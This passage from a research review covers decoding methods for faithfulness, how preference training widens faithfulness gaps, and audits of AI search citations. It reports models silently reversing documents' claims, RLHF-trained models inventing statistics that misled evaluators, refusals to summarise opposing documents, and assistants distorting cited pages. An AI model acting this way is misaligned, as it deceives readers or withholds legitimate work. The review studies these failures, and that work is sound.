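| $a = 0.5$ | 30 | 31.6 | "Joan", 1.05 to 1 |
| $a = 1$ | 30 | 100 | "Joan", about 3.3 to 1 |
| $a = 2$ | 30 | 1,000 | "Joan", about 33 to 1 |

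Shi and colleagues used $a = 0.5$ for summaries and $a = 1$ for tasks in which the source contradicts what the model has learned. One of those tasks, NQ-Swap, pairs questions with passages in which another name replaces the true answer. The language model LLaMA-30B gave the passage's answer 9.6% of the time with ordinary decoding and 37.7% with context-aware decoding. On XSum, its score on an automatic test of agreement with the source rose from 47.7 to 66.4.

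One XSum article reported that the Irish actor Lally had died in hospital on Tuesday. Ordinary decoding gave him the first name Pat and an age of 82, neither of which was in the article. Context-aware decoding produced "Actor Lally, best known for Glenroe and Ballykissangel, has died in hospital on Tuesday", which is correct and readable.

These results are good evidence that habit causes some unfaithful output, since the model stayed the same. But the formula can turn a right answer into a wrong one. Suppose habit favours the right name 50 to 1, and a distracting phrase in the source makes the source ratio 10 times as high for a wrong name as for the right one. Ordinary decoding still favours the right name 5 to 1. With $a = 1$, the odds become 100 to 50, or 2 to 1, in favour of the wrong name.

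*No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding* (Tao and Agrawal, 2026) reports cases in which context-aware decoding replaced a correct answer with a wrong one. In one case, the question was who played Dumbledore after the first actor died. The passage named Michael Gambon, and the model gave that answer with and without the passage. Context-aware decoding changed the answer to Richard Harris, the actor who had died. Tao and Agrawal's remedy is to use the prediction made without the passage whenever the model is confident in it and the passage barely changes it.

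Lee and colleagues measured both effects on the same six models, with $a = 1$. Context-aware decoding raised scores by 7.8 points when the passage contradicted the model's knowledge and lowered them by 2.1 when it didn't. Doubling $a$ increased the loss to 7.7 points. Their own method compares the full prompt with one that tells the model to ignore the passage and one that contains an unrelated passage. Weighting these two comparisons separately raised scores by 7.2 points on contradictory passages and 0.8 on ordinary ones. All the tests had short or multiple-choice answers, so they provide almost no evidence about fluency.

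Another option is to reduce the model's preference for frequent text only when its next-token prediction is uncertain. Van der Poel, Cotterell and Meister (2022), in *Mutual Information Alleviates Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, measured uncertainty by entropy, which is high when the probability is spread over many tokens. For BART, entropy averaged 3.1 at the first word of an unsupported passage and 2.4 at supported words. They suggest that an uncertain model favors text that is common in its training data.

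However, they measured this on the journalists' sentences from XSum, not on BART's own errors. Anyone who had read only the article would be unsure about a detail it didn't contain, so the result is weak evidence about how models make mistakes. When van der Poel and colleagues subtracted the source-free score at uncertain points in BART's summaries, one automatic measure of faithfulness rose from 0.126 to 0.128 and another fell from 0.232 to 0.227.

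### Boosting, blending and voting

*Context-Fidelity Boosting* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) adds a bonus to the score of every token that occurs in the source. A bonus of $\delta$ multiplies the token's odds by $e^{\delta}$, so a bonus above 1.1 would overcome the 3 to 1 odds against "Joan". More elaborate versions increase the bonus when the source strongly affects the next token, or favour the source words that seem most relevant.

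The simplest version should work best against extrinsic errors. It would do little to stop a system from giving March 5, 1898 as the date of a death, because that date is in the article and would get the bonus too.

On XSum, the version that adjusts the bonus to the source's influence raised Llama 3 8B's automatic faithfulness score to 66.9, compared with 45.8 for context-aware decoding. On NQ-Swap, where the model has to override a memorised answer, the same version was right 35% of the time, compared with 58% for context-aware decoding. When the source conflicts with a memorised answer, promoting the source's words apparently helps less than reducing the influence of what the model learned in training.

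*Breaking the Trade-Off Between Faithfulness and Expressiveness for Large Language Models* (Yang, Si and colleagues, 2026) addresses the opposite concern, that models given a source tend to copy it stiffly. Its method, Collaborative Decoding, blends the predictions made with and without the source, which amounts to raising the source ratio to a power between 0 and 1. This gives the prediction made without the source more influence than it has in ordinary decoding. At a power of 0.5, the odds for "John" would rise from 3 to 1 to about 9.5 to 1. The method limits this influence by relying more on the source when the two predictions disagree, then reranks the leading tokens to favour those closely related to the source.

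Yang and colleagues tested this on conversations in which Llama 2 7B had to use a given piece of information. They scored expressiveness automatically by how varied the wording was, how well the reply fit the conversation, and how far it avoided copying long passages from the source. The table shows the score for avoiding copying and the share of replies that an automated judge classified as faithful.

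| Decoding method | Avoids copying | Faithful replies (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (most probable token) | 30.0 | 86.9 |
| Context-aware | 21.7 | 90.4 |
| Collaborative, without reranking | 33.9 | 85.5 |
| Collaborative, complete | 29.9 | 90.8 |

In the first three rows, replies are more faithful and copy more when habit has less influence, which fits the equation well. Reranking restores faithfulness but removes the gain in original wording. The complete method still does better than ordinary decoding on the other two measures of expressiveness.

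These measures don't test fluency, but Yang and colleagues also had five people compare replies in 200 conversations. The raters preferred Collaborative Decoding 1.5 times as often as ordinary decoding for naturalness, and 5.5 times as often as context-aware decoding for creativity. In one conversation, a user asked about Madonna's famous songs and the source listed her albums. Context-aware decoding copied part of the list. Collaborative Decoding opened with "Of course! She's had many!", which sounds more conversational, but it then named albums too.

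Consensus decoding chooses among finished summaries without changing the token probabilities. In *Enhancing Factuality through Consensus and Consistency in Summarization Using Minimum Bayes Risk*, Soetedjo, Sakai and colleagues (2026) generate 16 candidate summaries and another 64 to compare them with. They score each candidate on its agreement with those 64 and, with a third of the weight, on its agreement with the article.

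Agreement among summaries can filter out an error that appears in only a few of them, but it can't correct a consistent bias. If three quarters of the summaries wrongly name John Smith as the winner, only a comparison with the article can reveal the error.

The automatic results depend on how the system generates its candidate summaries. On CNN/DailyMail, one measure of agreement with the article rose from 39.4 to 52.4 with random sampling, but fell from 68.4 to 65.9 with a search for varied but probable summaries.

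### Does greater faithfulness make text less readable?

Habit contains both the grammar of a sentence and its most predictable wrong names, so a method that suppresses habit could damage the grammar too. Replacing "John" with "Joan" costs nothing in fluency, but blocking a word like "the" would. Three of the studies had people rate both qualities from 1 to 5:

| Comparison | Faithfulness | Fluency |
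|---|---|---|
| King and colleagues, XSum: ordinary search → constrained search | 3.91 → 4.19 | 4.79 → 4.65 |
| King and colleagues, scientific concepts: ordinary search → constrained search | 3.61 → 4.08 | 4.54 → 4.34 |
| Soetedjo and colleagues, CNN/DailyMail: no reranking → consensus and source check | 4.79 → 4.87 | 4.71 → 4.73 |
| Zhang and colleagues, news and questions: context-aware decoding → Context-Fidelity Boosting | 3.82 → 4.31 | 4.15 → 4.18 |

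The clearest loss of fluency comes from King and colleagues' method, which rejects words that seem to lack support in the source. A word passes if the model is confident in it, if it resembles the part of the source the model is attending to, or if it is very common. When every likely word fails, the system deletes the previous word and tries a different one. King and colleagues argue that some loss of fluency is inevitable because the most probable text is also extremely fluent. Exempting common words may have kept the loss small.

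The method can also decline to write a summary, which makes its gain in faithfulness look larger than it is. On XSum, it produced 211 summaries where ordinary search produced 282. The ordinary summaries of the skipped articles scored 0.44 points below the overall average for faithfulness. Leaving those articles out would raise the ordinary score from 3.91 to about 4.06, so about half of the apparent improvement comes from skipping difficult articles.

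Soetedjo and colleagues' result is encouraging but slight. It comes from only 50 articles, and two other versions of the method scored a little lower than the unreranked summaries on both qualities. The starting score for faithfulness was also 4.79, which left little room for improvement.

Zhang and colleagues report a larger gain in faithfulness with no apparent loss of fluency, but their raters saw no output from ordinary decoding, so all three methods they rated could be less fluent than it. Half of the examples came from NQ-Swap, where the boosting method they used gave the right answer less often than context-aware decoding for every model. The advantage in faithfulness may therefore come mostly from the news summaries.

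For other methods, the only evidence on readability comes from automatic scores. Shi and colleagues and van der Poel and colleagues measured how closely summaries matched the references, which is a weak test of grammar. *Fidelity-Enriched Contrastive Search* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2023) favours tokens that resemble the source and penalises repetition. Compared with a similar method without the preference for the source, it raised automatic faithfulness scores on news summaries by 19% to 28% and lowered diversity by 0.2% to 5%. In conversations, the smallest model's diversity fell by 35%. The diversity score counts repeated word sequences, so it would detect a summary that kept repeating "camera" but not an ungrammatical sentence without repetition.

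## How training on instructions and preferences affects faithfulness

Context-aware decoding and similar methods leave the trained model unchanged. Developers also influence faithfulness earlier, when they turn a model that only continues text into an assistant. They make this change mostly by training the model on instructions and preferences.

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers collect prompts with example answers and train the model to make those answers more probable. If the examples are summaries that stick to their articles, the model learns to do the same, but if the examples are all advice and poems, it gets no practice in using a source.

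In preference optimisation, they collect pairs of answers to the same prompt and mark one answer in each pair as better. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a common form of it. Let $x$ be the prompt, including any source, $y^+$ the chosen answer and $y^-$ the rejected one. If $p_0$ gives the model's probabilities before this stage and $p$ its current ones, DPO trains the model to increase

$$m = \log\frac{p(y^+ \mid x)}{p_0(y^+ \mid x)} - \log\frac{p(y^- \mid x)}{p_0(y^- \mid x)}.$$

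Doubling the probability of the chosen answer has the same effect on $m$ as halving that of the rejected one. The formula contains no check against the source, so its effect on faithfulness depends on how people chose between the answers. If someone preferred the smoother of two election summaries and missed that it wrongly named John Smith as the winner, DPO makes that mistake more likely.

### Instruction tuning and the use of a source

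In *Dancing in Chains*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) studied the effects of giving a model two kinds of supervised training in sequence. They first trained LLaMA-7B, a small model from 2023, to answer questions from passages and to summarise news. They then trained it on general instructions, leaving out every example that came with a source text.

The second round made the model much better at following instructions, with GPT-4's rating rising from 0.30 to 0.74, but its faithfulness score on summaries and full-sentence answers fell from 0.82 to 0.55. Instruction-tuned models write longer answers, which can contain more unsupported statements. Length doesn't fully explain the drop, though, because even outputs no longer than the reference answer became much less faithful.

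Some of the fall may come from how the researchers measured faithfulness. A classifier compared each output sentence with one source sentence at a time and kept the best match. A correct sentence that combined two source sentences could therefore get a low score.

The researchers also ran the experiment in the other direction, starting with Vicuna-7B, a version of LLaMA-7B that already had training on chat conversations. Training it only on source-based tasks made it more faithful but worse at following instructions:

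| Further training of Vicuna-7B | Faithfulness | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.43 | 0.79 |
| Source-based tasks only | 0.82 | 0.49 |
| Both kinds of task, mixed | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Mixed, then RESET | 0.92 | 0.77 |

Wu and colleagues propose a remedy called RESET. The model trained on the mixture writes several answers to each prompt at different randomness settings. Automated judges score the answers, and the model trains again on the best ones. The version in the table needed only 2,000 answers. The same classifier helped choose the training answers and graded the finished model, so part of the gain may come from the model fitting that classifier better.

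The mixed-training results suggest that "forgetting" describes Wu and colleagues' findings better than "trade-off", the term they use. A model trained on both skills kept nearly all of each, while a model trained on only one lost much of the other. The experiment also provides little evidence about fluency, because a model can write perfect English and still ignore an instruction.

### Documents that contradict the model

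The sources in that study were mostly ordinary news and reference passages. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (Zahraei, Singh and colleagues, 2026) examined sources whose main claim conflicts with what a model would normally output.

They made 940 pairs of documents, averaging 264 words each. Both documents in a pair use the same template, which announces the conclusion of a large study by many institutions. In one, the study confirms a claim that models generally accept, such as that babies should sleep on their backs to reduce the risk of sudden death. In the other, it confirms an opposing claim, such as that babies sleep most safely on their stomachs. The researchers asked each model to summarise each document in one sentence, and an LLM judge decided whether the summary was faithful.

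Their main measure is the FaithGap:

$$\text{FaithGap} = \text{faithful summaries of agreeing documents (\%)} - \text{faithful summaries of opposing documents (\%)}.$$

A FaithGap of zero means the model reports agreeing and opposing documents equally faithfully. Claude Sonnet 4.6 summarised 99.0% of the agreeing documents faithfully but only 66.7% of the opposing ones. This gap of 32.3 percentage points was the largest among 22 checkpoints, which are versions of models saved at particular stages of training. The smallest gap, 3.8 points, came from a version of the open model Tulu-3 8B that had only SFT, without safety examples.

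Every checkpoint summarised at least 94% of the agreeing documents faithfully, so the models could do the task. On contested political, historical and scientific questions, where a model has no firm answer of its own, the gap was never more than five points in either direction.

Larger models often had larger gaps. The gap was 7.2 points for Llama-3.1 8B and 26.1 for the 70B version. Asking the 70B model to reason step by step before summarising increased its gap to 40.7.

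In some pairs, the claim the model would reject is also offensive or dangerous. For example, one pair contrasts the statement that race does not determine behaviour with the statement that "Black people are harder to work with". Pairs about facts and mathematics have this problem less often, and their average gap was 16.8 points, compared with 30.7 on safety topics (false claims about health and science, and prejudice against social groups). A conflict with the model's knowledge is therefore enough to produce a gap, though offensive or dangerous content seems to widen it.

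### Silent reversals, refusals and disclaimers

A FaithGap combines failures that affect readers very differently. One document claimed that same-sex parents raise psychologically damaged children, but GPT-4o's summary said that the study had found no evidence of harm. This is a silent reversal, because someone who read only the summary would think the document made the opposite claim.

When Llama-3.1 70B refused to summarise a racist document, the reader learned little about its contents but could see that something was missing. In another case, a summary reported a claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism and added in brackets that this contradicts established evidence. Zahraei and colleagues count this as faithful because the reader can tell the document's claim from the model's comment.

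The next table covers only the opposing documents on safety topics. Each figure is a percentage of a model's summaries, and "faithful" includes summaries with a separate disclaimer.

| Model | Faithful | Silent reversal | Refusal | Other changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu-3 70B after SFT | 90.9 | 6.2 | 0 | 2.8 |
| Tulu-3 70B after DPO | 36.3 | 46.9 | 0 | 16.8 |
| GPT-4o | 60.4 | 14.5 | 1.3 | 23.8 |
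| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 42.0 | 1.3 | 46.6 | 10.1 |

Tulu-3 70B after DPO and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had nearly the same FaithGap across all topics, at 31.2 and 32.3 points. But on safety topics, Tulu-3 reversed almost half of the documents without any sign of it, while Claude mostly refused, which would frustrate users more often than mislead them.

The main change in Tulu-3 70B after DPO was that it failed seven times as often. Silent reversals made up about two thirds of its failures after SFT and about three quarters after DPO. Zahraei and colleagues conclude that DPO trains away the hedges and disclaimers that would have made a summary's changes to its source visible, but the figures for this model don't support that. Hedged summaries rose from 2.3% to 4.9%, and the model added no disclaimers before or after DPO.

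The "other changes" include some summaries that a different grader would accept. Under its instructions, the judge counts "according to the document" as hedging if the document presented its claim as proven. Rashkin and colleagues, in their two-stage test, put almost the same words before every summary before checking it. A summary that reversed the document's claim without saying so would fail both tests.

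### What in the training causes the gap

Zahraei and colleagues had copies of four models from several stages of training. The final stage was reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers can be checked automatically. The table gives the FaithGap after each stage, in percentage points.

| Model | SFT | DPO | Final stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu-3 8B | 6.3 | 26.1 | 23.2 |
| Tulu-3 70B | 4.2 | 31.2 | 31.4 |
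| OLMo-3 7B | 5.0 | 11.3 | 11.6 |
| OLMo-3 32B | 12.3 | 24.7 | 21.0 |

The gap at least doubled during DPO in every case, and the final stage did little to narrow it. The researchers suggest that the preference pairs caused the increase. If people rated answers worse for repeating a harmful claim, the model would learn that repeating the claim is penalized more than misreporting the document.

To test the role of safety training, they trained their own models from Llama-3.1 8B, with and without examples in which an assistant refuses, warns or redirects the user for safety reasons. After DPO, the gap on safety topics was 40.4 points with those examples and 32.9 without. Removing the examples therefore eliminated less than a fifth of the gap, although the researchers call safety training a primary driver of the problem. They used a language model to filter out the examples, and it may have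 missed some. On facts and mathematics, the gap was larger without the safety examples, at 25.0 points instead of 20.8.

In another experiment, they started from the SFT version of Tulu-3 8B and ran DPO with new pairs in which the chosen answer was always the faithful summary of an opposing document. The gap was 10.7 points, about half the 21.6 points for the standard DPO model under the same prompt. This is good evidence that the choice of pairs affects the gap and that DPO doesn't have to produce one of 20 points or more.

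The result is weaker evidence that the new pairs teach faithfulness, because the SFT model had a gap of only 6.3 points before either kind of DPO. Training on the new pairs avoided most of the usual increase but didn't reduce the gap below that starting point. The researchers also didn't check whether the retrained model had become less safe or less capable.

### Should a summary repeat a dangerous falsehood?

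There is a strong case against repeating a dangerous claim without comment. A parent who reads that a major study found stomach sleeping safest for babies might act on it, and a one-sentence summary leaves out details of the document that could have made the parent suspicious. The model usually can't tell whether its reader is a worried parent or a researcher who collects misinformation.

Zahraei and colleagues reply that reporting a document is different from giving advice. A parent who asks how a baby should sleep needs correct advice, whatever the document says, but someone who asks what the document says needs an accurate report. The model can add a separate warning without lowering its faithfulness score.

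This is a convincing argument against silent reversals. A health official who used summaries to find dangerous leaflets would miss one that recommended stomach sleeping if the summary reversed its advice. But the scoring is harder to defend. A refusal counts as a failure, and so does a summary that reports the claim and then corrects it in a sentence beginning with "however". A summary that repeats the claim with no warning gets full marks. A model could therefore get a FaithGap of zero by repeating every false claim it was given.

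Telling a model to be faithful can also discourage useful warnings. The researchers told models to report only what the document stated and to add no knowledge, opinion or judgment of their own. This raised GPT-4o's faithfulness on opposing documents from 78.6% to 96.1% but lowered Gemma-3 12B's from 86.7% to 80.1%. Gemma had often reported prejudiced claims with a disclaimer. Under the new instruction, it stopped adding disclaimers and reported fewer of the claims faithfully.

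### Real posts, automated judging and fluency

The documents in the 940 pairs are artificial, written to make every claim look as credible as possible. Zahraei and colleagues also tested seven models on 328 real Reddit posts containing health misinformation. When simply asked for a summary, the models were unfaithful to between 37% and 46% of the posts, mostly because they hedged. Silent reversals almost disappeared, occurring in two of 4,592 responses. Llama-3.1 70B, which had reversed 27.5% of the artificial safety documents, reversed 0.3% of the posts.

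The posts averaged only 38 words and made their claims less forcefully, which may explain the difference. Tulu-3 wasn't among the seven models, so it's unknown whether its much higher rate of reversals would carry over to real posts. The rates on the artificial documents show what models can do under unfavourable conditions, but they don't measure how often users encounter this behaviour.

The study also relies on one LLM judge, Qwen-2.5 32B. The judge agreed with the majority of five human annotators about faithfulness on all 100 sampled outputs. That is reassuring, but the sample was small and all its outputs came from one model.

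The silent reversals quoted in the study are well-formed sentences, so they are clear examples of fluent, unfaithful text. But the researchers did not score fluency before and after DPO, so their results cannot show that models became less faithful by becoming more fluent.

In a side experiment, Zahraei and colleagues scored pairs of answers with Tulu-3's reward model, a program trained to predict which answers people prefer. When both answers came from templates of similar length and fluency, the model gave the faithful one a higher score in 78.6% of the pairs on safety topics. When the answers were real model outputs, neither kind scored clearly higher on those topics. The researchers attribute this to the quality of the writing, since the unfaithful outputs were often fluent, well-structured corrections. If they are right, good writing can cancel out the reward model's tendency to score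 faithful answers higher, but they didn't test this separately.

### Convincing answers about a passage

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues asked whether training for human approval makes answers more convincing without making them more correct. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a reward model usually learns to predict people's judgments, and the language model then learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

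The researchers gave LLaMA-2-7B passages of about 5,000 tokens, each with a question and two possible answers, and had it choose an answer and argue for it. They used two reward models in separate runs. One was trained on judgments of similar arguments, and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models. Then 35 people, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, judged the model's answers before and after RLHF. They could consult the passage but had only three minutes per question, far too little time to read it all.

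After training with the general reward model, people accepted the model's answers 9.4 percentage points more often, but its accuracy did not improve. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF, the share of answers that people accepted rose from 46.7% to 70.2%. With the specialised reward model, that share rose from 41.0% to 65.1%.

One question was about redirecting funds to open-access journals. The trained model defended the wrong answer with invented statistics presented as quotations. An evaluator accepted the answer and cited the statistics as a reason. Before RLHF, the model also made up evidence, but it was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant. The model might also start by defending one answer and end by defending the other, which revealed the mistake. RLHF seems to have made the arguments more coherent without giving them better support from the passage.

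The researchers also trained models to maximise correctness instead of predicted approval. Those models answered correctly more often, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that the problem came from the reward rather than from reinforcement learning in general.

The result is now in serious doubt. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, reported major bugs in the original code that made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. They fixed the problems in one of the experiments and found no evidence for the original claims. In a forum post, they acknowledge that their evidence is "not comprehensive". They argue that the original experiments provide little evidence about whether ordinary RLHF makes models misleading, even if RLHF gives them an incentive to mislead.

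*Machine Bullshit* (2025), a study of misleading language, provides some indirect support for the original idea. It reports that RLHF raised the share of responses with a perfect satisfaction rating to more than 80%. On the Marketplace benchmark, the trained model also used more empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and statements that were true but misleading. These tests didn't measure whether answers agreed with a source passage, so they can't replace a full replication of Wen and colleagues' experiment.

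## Deployed search engines and assistants that cite sources

Wen and colleagues gave their evaluators a passage to check each answer against. People who ask a search engine or assistant a question usually have no such passage. Many of these products therefore find web pages, write an answer from them and link to the pages so that readers can check it. Since 2023, several teams have collected answers from live products and measured how often the linked pages support them.

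### From question to cited answer

The usual method, retrieval-augmented generation, has three steps:

1. The system sends the question, or search queries derived from it, to a search engine and collects text from the results.
2. It puts the question and this text into a language model's prompt, and the model writes an answer.
3. It attaches citations. The model may write them as it goes, or a program may look for matching pages once the answer exists.

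Each step can cause an unsupported claim. The search may miss the right page, the model may rely on patterns from its training instead of the page, or the citation may link to the wrong page. In all three cases, the reader sees a well-written sentence with a link that doesn't support it.

In an audit of four search engines, Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, define two measures of how well citations work. Citation recall is the share of statements that their citations fully support. It covers every statement about the world, even one as obvious as "The Pope is Catholic". Citation precision is the share of citations that support their statement. If $N$ is the number of citations, $T_f$ the number that fully support their statement and $T_p$ the number that usefully support part of it, then

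$$\text{precision} = \frac{T_f + T_p}{N}.$$

A citation that partly supports a statement counts towards $T_p$ only if no single citation supports the whole statement but all of the statement's citations together do. Annotators judged support using the "according to" test of Rashkin and colleagues.

One answer in the study was about discoveries by the James Webb Space Telescope. It had three sentences, shortened here:

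| Sentence | Cited page | Support |
|---|---|---|
| The telescope can look into the dust clouds where stars form. | None | None |
| It took the first direct image of an exoplanet, and photographed the Pillars of Creation. | NASA, on the first exoplanet the telescope confirmed | None |
| | CNN, on the Pillars of Creation | Partial |
| It will study the next object to arrive from interstellar space. | NASA, on that plan | Full |

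Only the last sentence has full support, so recall is 1/3. Precision is also 1/3, because the CNN page covers half of the second sentence and nothing covers the other half. If the second sentence reported only that the telescope had confirmed its first exoplanet and photographed the Pillars, each page would support half of it, and together they would support all of it. Recall would rise to 2/3 and precision to 3/3.

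A system needs to do well on both measures. One that cited every page on the internet after each sentence would have high recall, but its precision would be very low and its citations useless.

### Four search engines in 2023

Liu and colleagues put 1,450 queries to each of four engines in February and March 2023. The queries included old Google searches, new questions from Reddit and essay questions from an Oxford college's entrance exam. Thirty-four annotators rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed that each answer was fluent and cohesive and, separately, that it was helpful and informative. They then checked the citations.

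| Engine | Fluency | Usefulness | Citation recall (%) | Citation precision (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 4.40 | 4.34 | 58.7 | 89.5 |
| NeevaAI | 4.43 | 4.48 | 67.6 | 72.0 |
| perplexity.ai | 4.51 | 4.56 | 68.7 | 72.7 |
| YouChat | 4.59 | 4.62 | 11.1 | 63.6 |

On average, citations fully supported 51.5% of the statements (recall), and 74.5% of citations supported their statement. The engines' fluency ratings differed by less than 0.2 points, but their recall differed by 58 percentage points, so a fluency rating was almost no help in finding the engine whose answers a reader could verify. YouChat had the highest fluency rating and the worst citations. It left many statements uncited, though some of those may have been true.

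Across the four engines, the correlation between citation precision and perceived usefulness was −0.96. Liu and colleagues suggest that copying explains this correlation. An engine that copies a sentence from a page can easily cite that page accurately, but the sentence may not answer the question. For example, when they asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, the search results were about biological evolution. Bing Chat copied from those results, so its citations were accurate but its answer was of little use.

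Bing Chat copied the most, with a word-overlap (BLEU) score of 44 between its statements and the supporting text, compared with 22 to 30 for the other engines. But perplexity.ai copied the least and still came second in both precision and usefulness, so the evidence for the copying explanation depends heavily on Bing Chat.

Four engines are also very few for a correlation. By the usual 5% test, a correlation among four points must exceed 0.95 in magnitude to be significant, which −0.96 barely does. The averages in the table give a correlation of about −0.84 between precision and fluency, which is not significant. The audit is therefore strong evidence of a gap between fluency and faithfulness, but only weak evidence of a trade-off.

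### Larger models and more passages

The four engines differed in many ways. In *Characterizing Attribution and Fluency Tradeoffs for Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models*, Aksitov, Chang and Shakeri (2023) ran the models themselves, so they could change one thing at a time. They had three sizes of Google's model PaLM continue the same 100 conversations, and varied the evidence in the prompt and the randomness of word choice. They measured fluency and attribution (whether the evidence supports the reply) with automatic scorers that they had checked against human ratings. Fluency here meant that a reply made sense in the conversation, so a grammatical reply that missed the point scored badly.

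Aksitov and colleagues found that larger models did much better on both fluency and attribution. They also found that supplying several retrieved passages instead of one improved attribution but reduced fluency.

These results are compatible because the first compares different models and the second compares different prompts for the same model. A larger model makes better use of its prompt, which improves both qualities. But any one model's prompt has limited room, which the researchers simulated by removing the oldest turns of a conversation as they added evidence. With more evidence and less of the conversation in the prompt, the model's replies were better supported but made less sense.

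The trade-off in that experiment therefore comes from competition for space, so it should matter less for a model that accepts much longer prompts. But extra passages can also make an answer harder to write. In the 2023 audit, fluency was lowest, at 4.36, on questions that required combining facts from tables or several pages, such as how many Grammys Beyoncé has won without Destiny's Child. When no page gave the answer, the engines often strung together loosely related facts about her awards.

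Aksitov and colleagues also found a way to improve the smallest model, which has 8 billion parameters, without retraining it. They generated replies from seven different prompts, discarded any that made no sense and kept the best supported of the rest. On a score combining how sensible and how well supported the replies were, the small model with this selection did about as well as the 540-billion-parameter model without it. The same automatic scorers chose the replies and graded them, so the real gain is probably smaller.

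### News answers in 2025

The engines that Liu and colleagues tested are long out of date. The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, coordinated a much larger audit of news answers in May and June 2025. According to the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions, in 14 languages, to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Journalists judged 2,709 answers for accuracy, sourcing, context, and the handling of opinion. An issue counted as "significant" if it could materially mislead the user.

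| Assistant | Any significant issue (%) | Significant sourcing issue (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76 | 72 |
| ChatGPT | 36 | 24 |
| Copilot | 37 | 15 |
| Perplexity | 30 | 15 |
| All four | 45 | 31 |

Gemini accounts for much of the overall sourcing figure; the other three assistants average 18%. Significant accuracy problems affected 20% of all answers.

Some errors distorted a cited page. The companion *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025) includes an answer in which Gemini stated that US tariffs on Canada and Mexico covered "fentanyl-related items". According to the White House page it cited, the tariffs punished the two countries for failing to act against fentanyl trafficking. ChatGPT named Francis as the current pope, although the page it cited included the news of his death and his successor, Leo XIV. Both are intrinsic errors, and nothing in the wording would alert a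 reader to them.

The 31% sourcing figure counts answers that had no sources or described them wrongly, as well as answers with unsupported claims, so it doesn't imply a citation precision of 69%. Each question began by asking the assistant to use the broadcaster's own material where possible, which may have led to sourcing errors that an ordinary question would not. The journalists who evaluated the answers also had a stake in the results, since their employers compete with the assistants for readers.

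Such rates go out of date quickly. Among the BBC's answers alone, the share with a significant issue fell from 51% in a study published in February 2025 to 37% in this one.

### Google's AI Overviews in 2026

Three audits in 2026 examined AI Overviews, the Gemini-written answers that Google shows above ordinary search results. All three used automated judges, but their figures were very different.

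Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, entered 55,393 trending searches in March and April and got 7,583 Overviews. They split these into single claims and checked each claim against the full text of every page the Overview cited. Of the 98,020 claims, 11.0% failed this check. No cited page mentioned 7.0% of the claims, a cited page contradicted 2.7%, and the pages disagreed with one another about 1.4%.

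*Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026) describes an audit for the New York Times by Oumi, which builds tools for detecting unsupported claims. The audit used 1,609 short factual questions with known answers and checked claims only against the passages that each AI Overview linked to. In *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), Agnoli, Barna and colleagues submitted 3,611 health questions in September and compared each statement with the pages cited for it.

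| | Questions | Text used for checking | Claims with support (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Trending searches | All pages the Overview cites | 89 |
| Webb | Short factual questions | Linked passages | 67 |
| Agnoli and colleagues | Health questions, often long | Pages cited for that statement | 47, or 57 after correction |

The correction in the last row adjusts for the classifier being too strict. In a sample of 100 statements, the classifier disagreed with human coders 19 times, and in 16 of those cases the coders found support that it had missed. The corrected figure still leaves out factual claims with no citation, which made up a fifth of all statements. Counting those as unsupported, as citation recall does, lowers the share of supported statements to about 40%. One Overview's answer to a parent included advice to keep a child awake after a bump on the head, which was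 not in any of the cited pages.

The gap is even wider for health alone. Xu and colleagues found support for 95% of health claims in the spring, compared with the corrected 57% in September. These figures come from different samples and tests, so they do not show that quality collapsed over five months. The 95% comes from only 74 Overviews of trending topics, and a claim passed if any page cited in the Overview supported it. The 57% comes from thousands of answers to questions OpenAI had collected for testing medical chatbots, and a statement passed only if its own citations supported it.

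Results also depend on whether an audit scores single claims or whole Overviews. Xu and colleagues found every claim supported in 42% of Overviews, and Webb reports that 39% were correct and fully supported. These figures are close even though the rates for single claims were 89% and 67%. Overviews had about 13 claims each in the first audit and about three in the second, so a typical Overview in the first had far more claims that could be unsupported.

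Google was not at fault for some of the failures. Xu and colleagues could support only 48% of claims in their climate category, mostly because weather forecasts had changed by the time they saved the cited pages. They also didn't collect social media posts. If those posts supported every doubtful claim in the Overviews that cited them, the overall failure rate would fall from 11.0% to about 5.3%.

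An audit can estimate how often a product's answers fail on a given set of questions, but it can't easily show why. Agnoli and colleagues also scored the Overviews against criteria written by physicians, and found no correlation (0.01) between how well the citations supported an answer and how accurate and complete it was. Overviews without citations scored about as well as the rest. Gemini may have answered mostly from what it learned in training, or Google's system may have found the citations after writing the answer. The cited pages may also have been out of date. Researchers would have to compare Gemini's answers with and without the retrieved pages to separate these explanations, which Google's search page doesn't allow.

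On 158 questions that Oumi ran under both Gemini 2 and Gemini 3, the share of Overviews with the correct answer rose from 89% to 94%, while the share that were both correct and fully supported fell from 52% to 38%. The model may have caused both shifts, but Google could have changed the search step or the length of the answers at the same time.

### Votes for citations that don't support the claim

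Better citations should help a product win users if people notice them. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a website where a user asks a question, sees answers from two unnamed models with web search, and votes for one. Between March and May 2025, the site collected 24,069 conversations and 12,652 votes on 13 models.

They analysed the votes with a model in which each system has an overall strength $s$ and each feature of an answer, such as its number of citations, can also affect the result:

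$$\log\frac{P(A\text{ wins})}{P(B\text{ wins})} = s_A - s_B + \sum_k \beta_k z_k.$$

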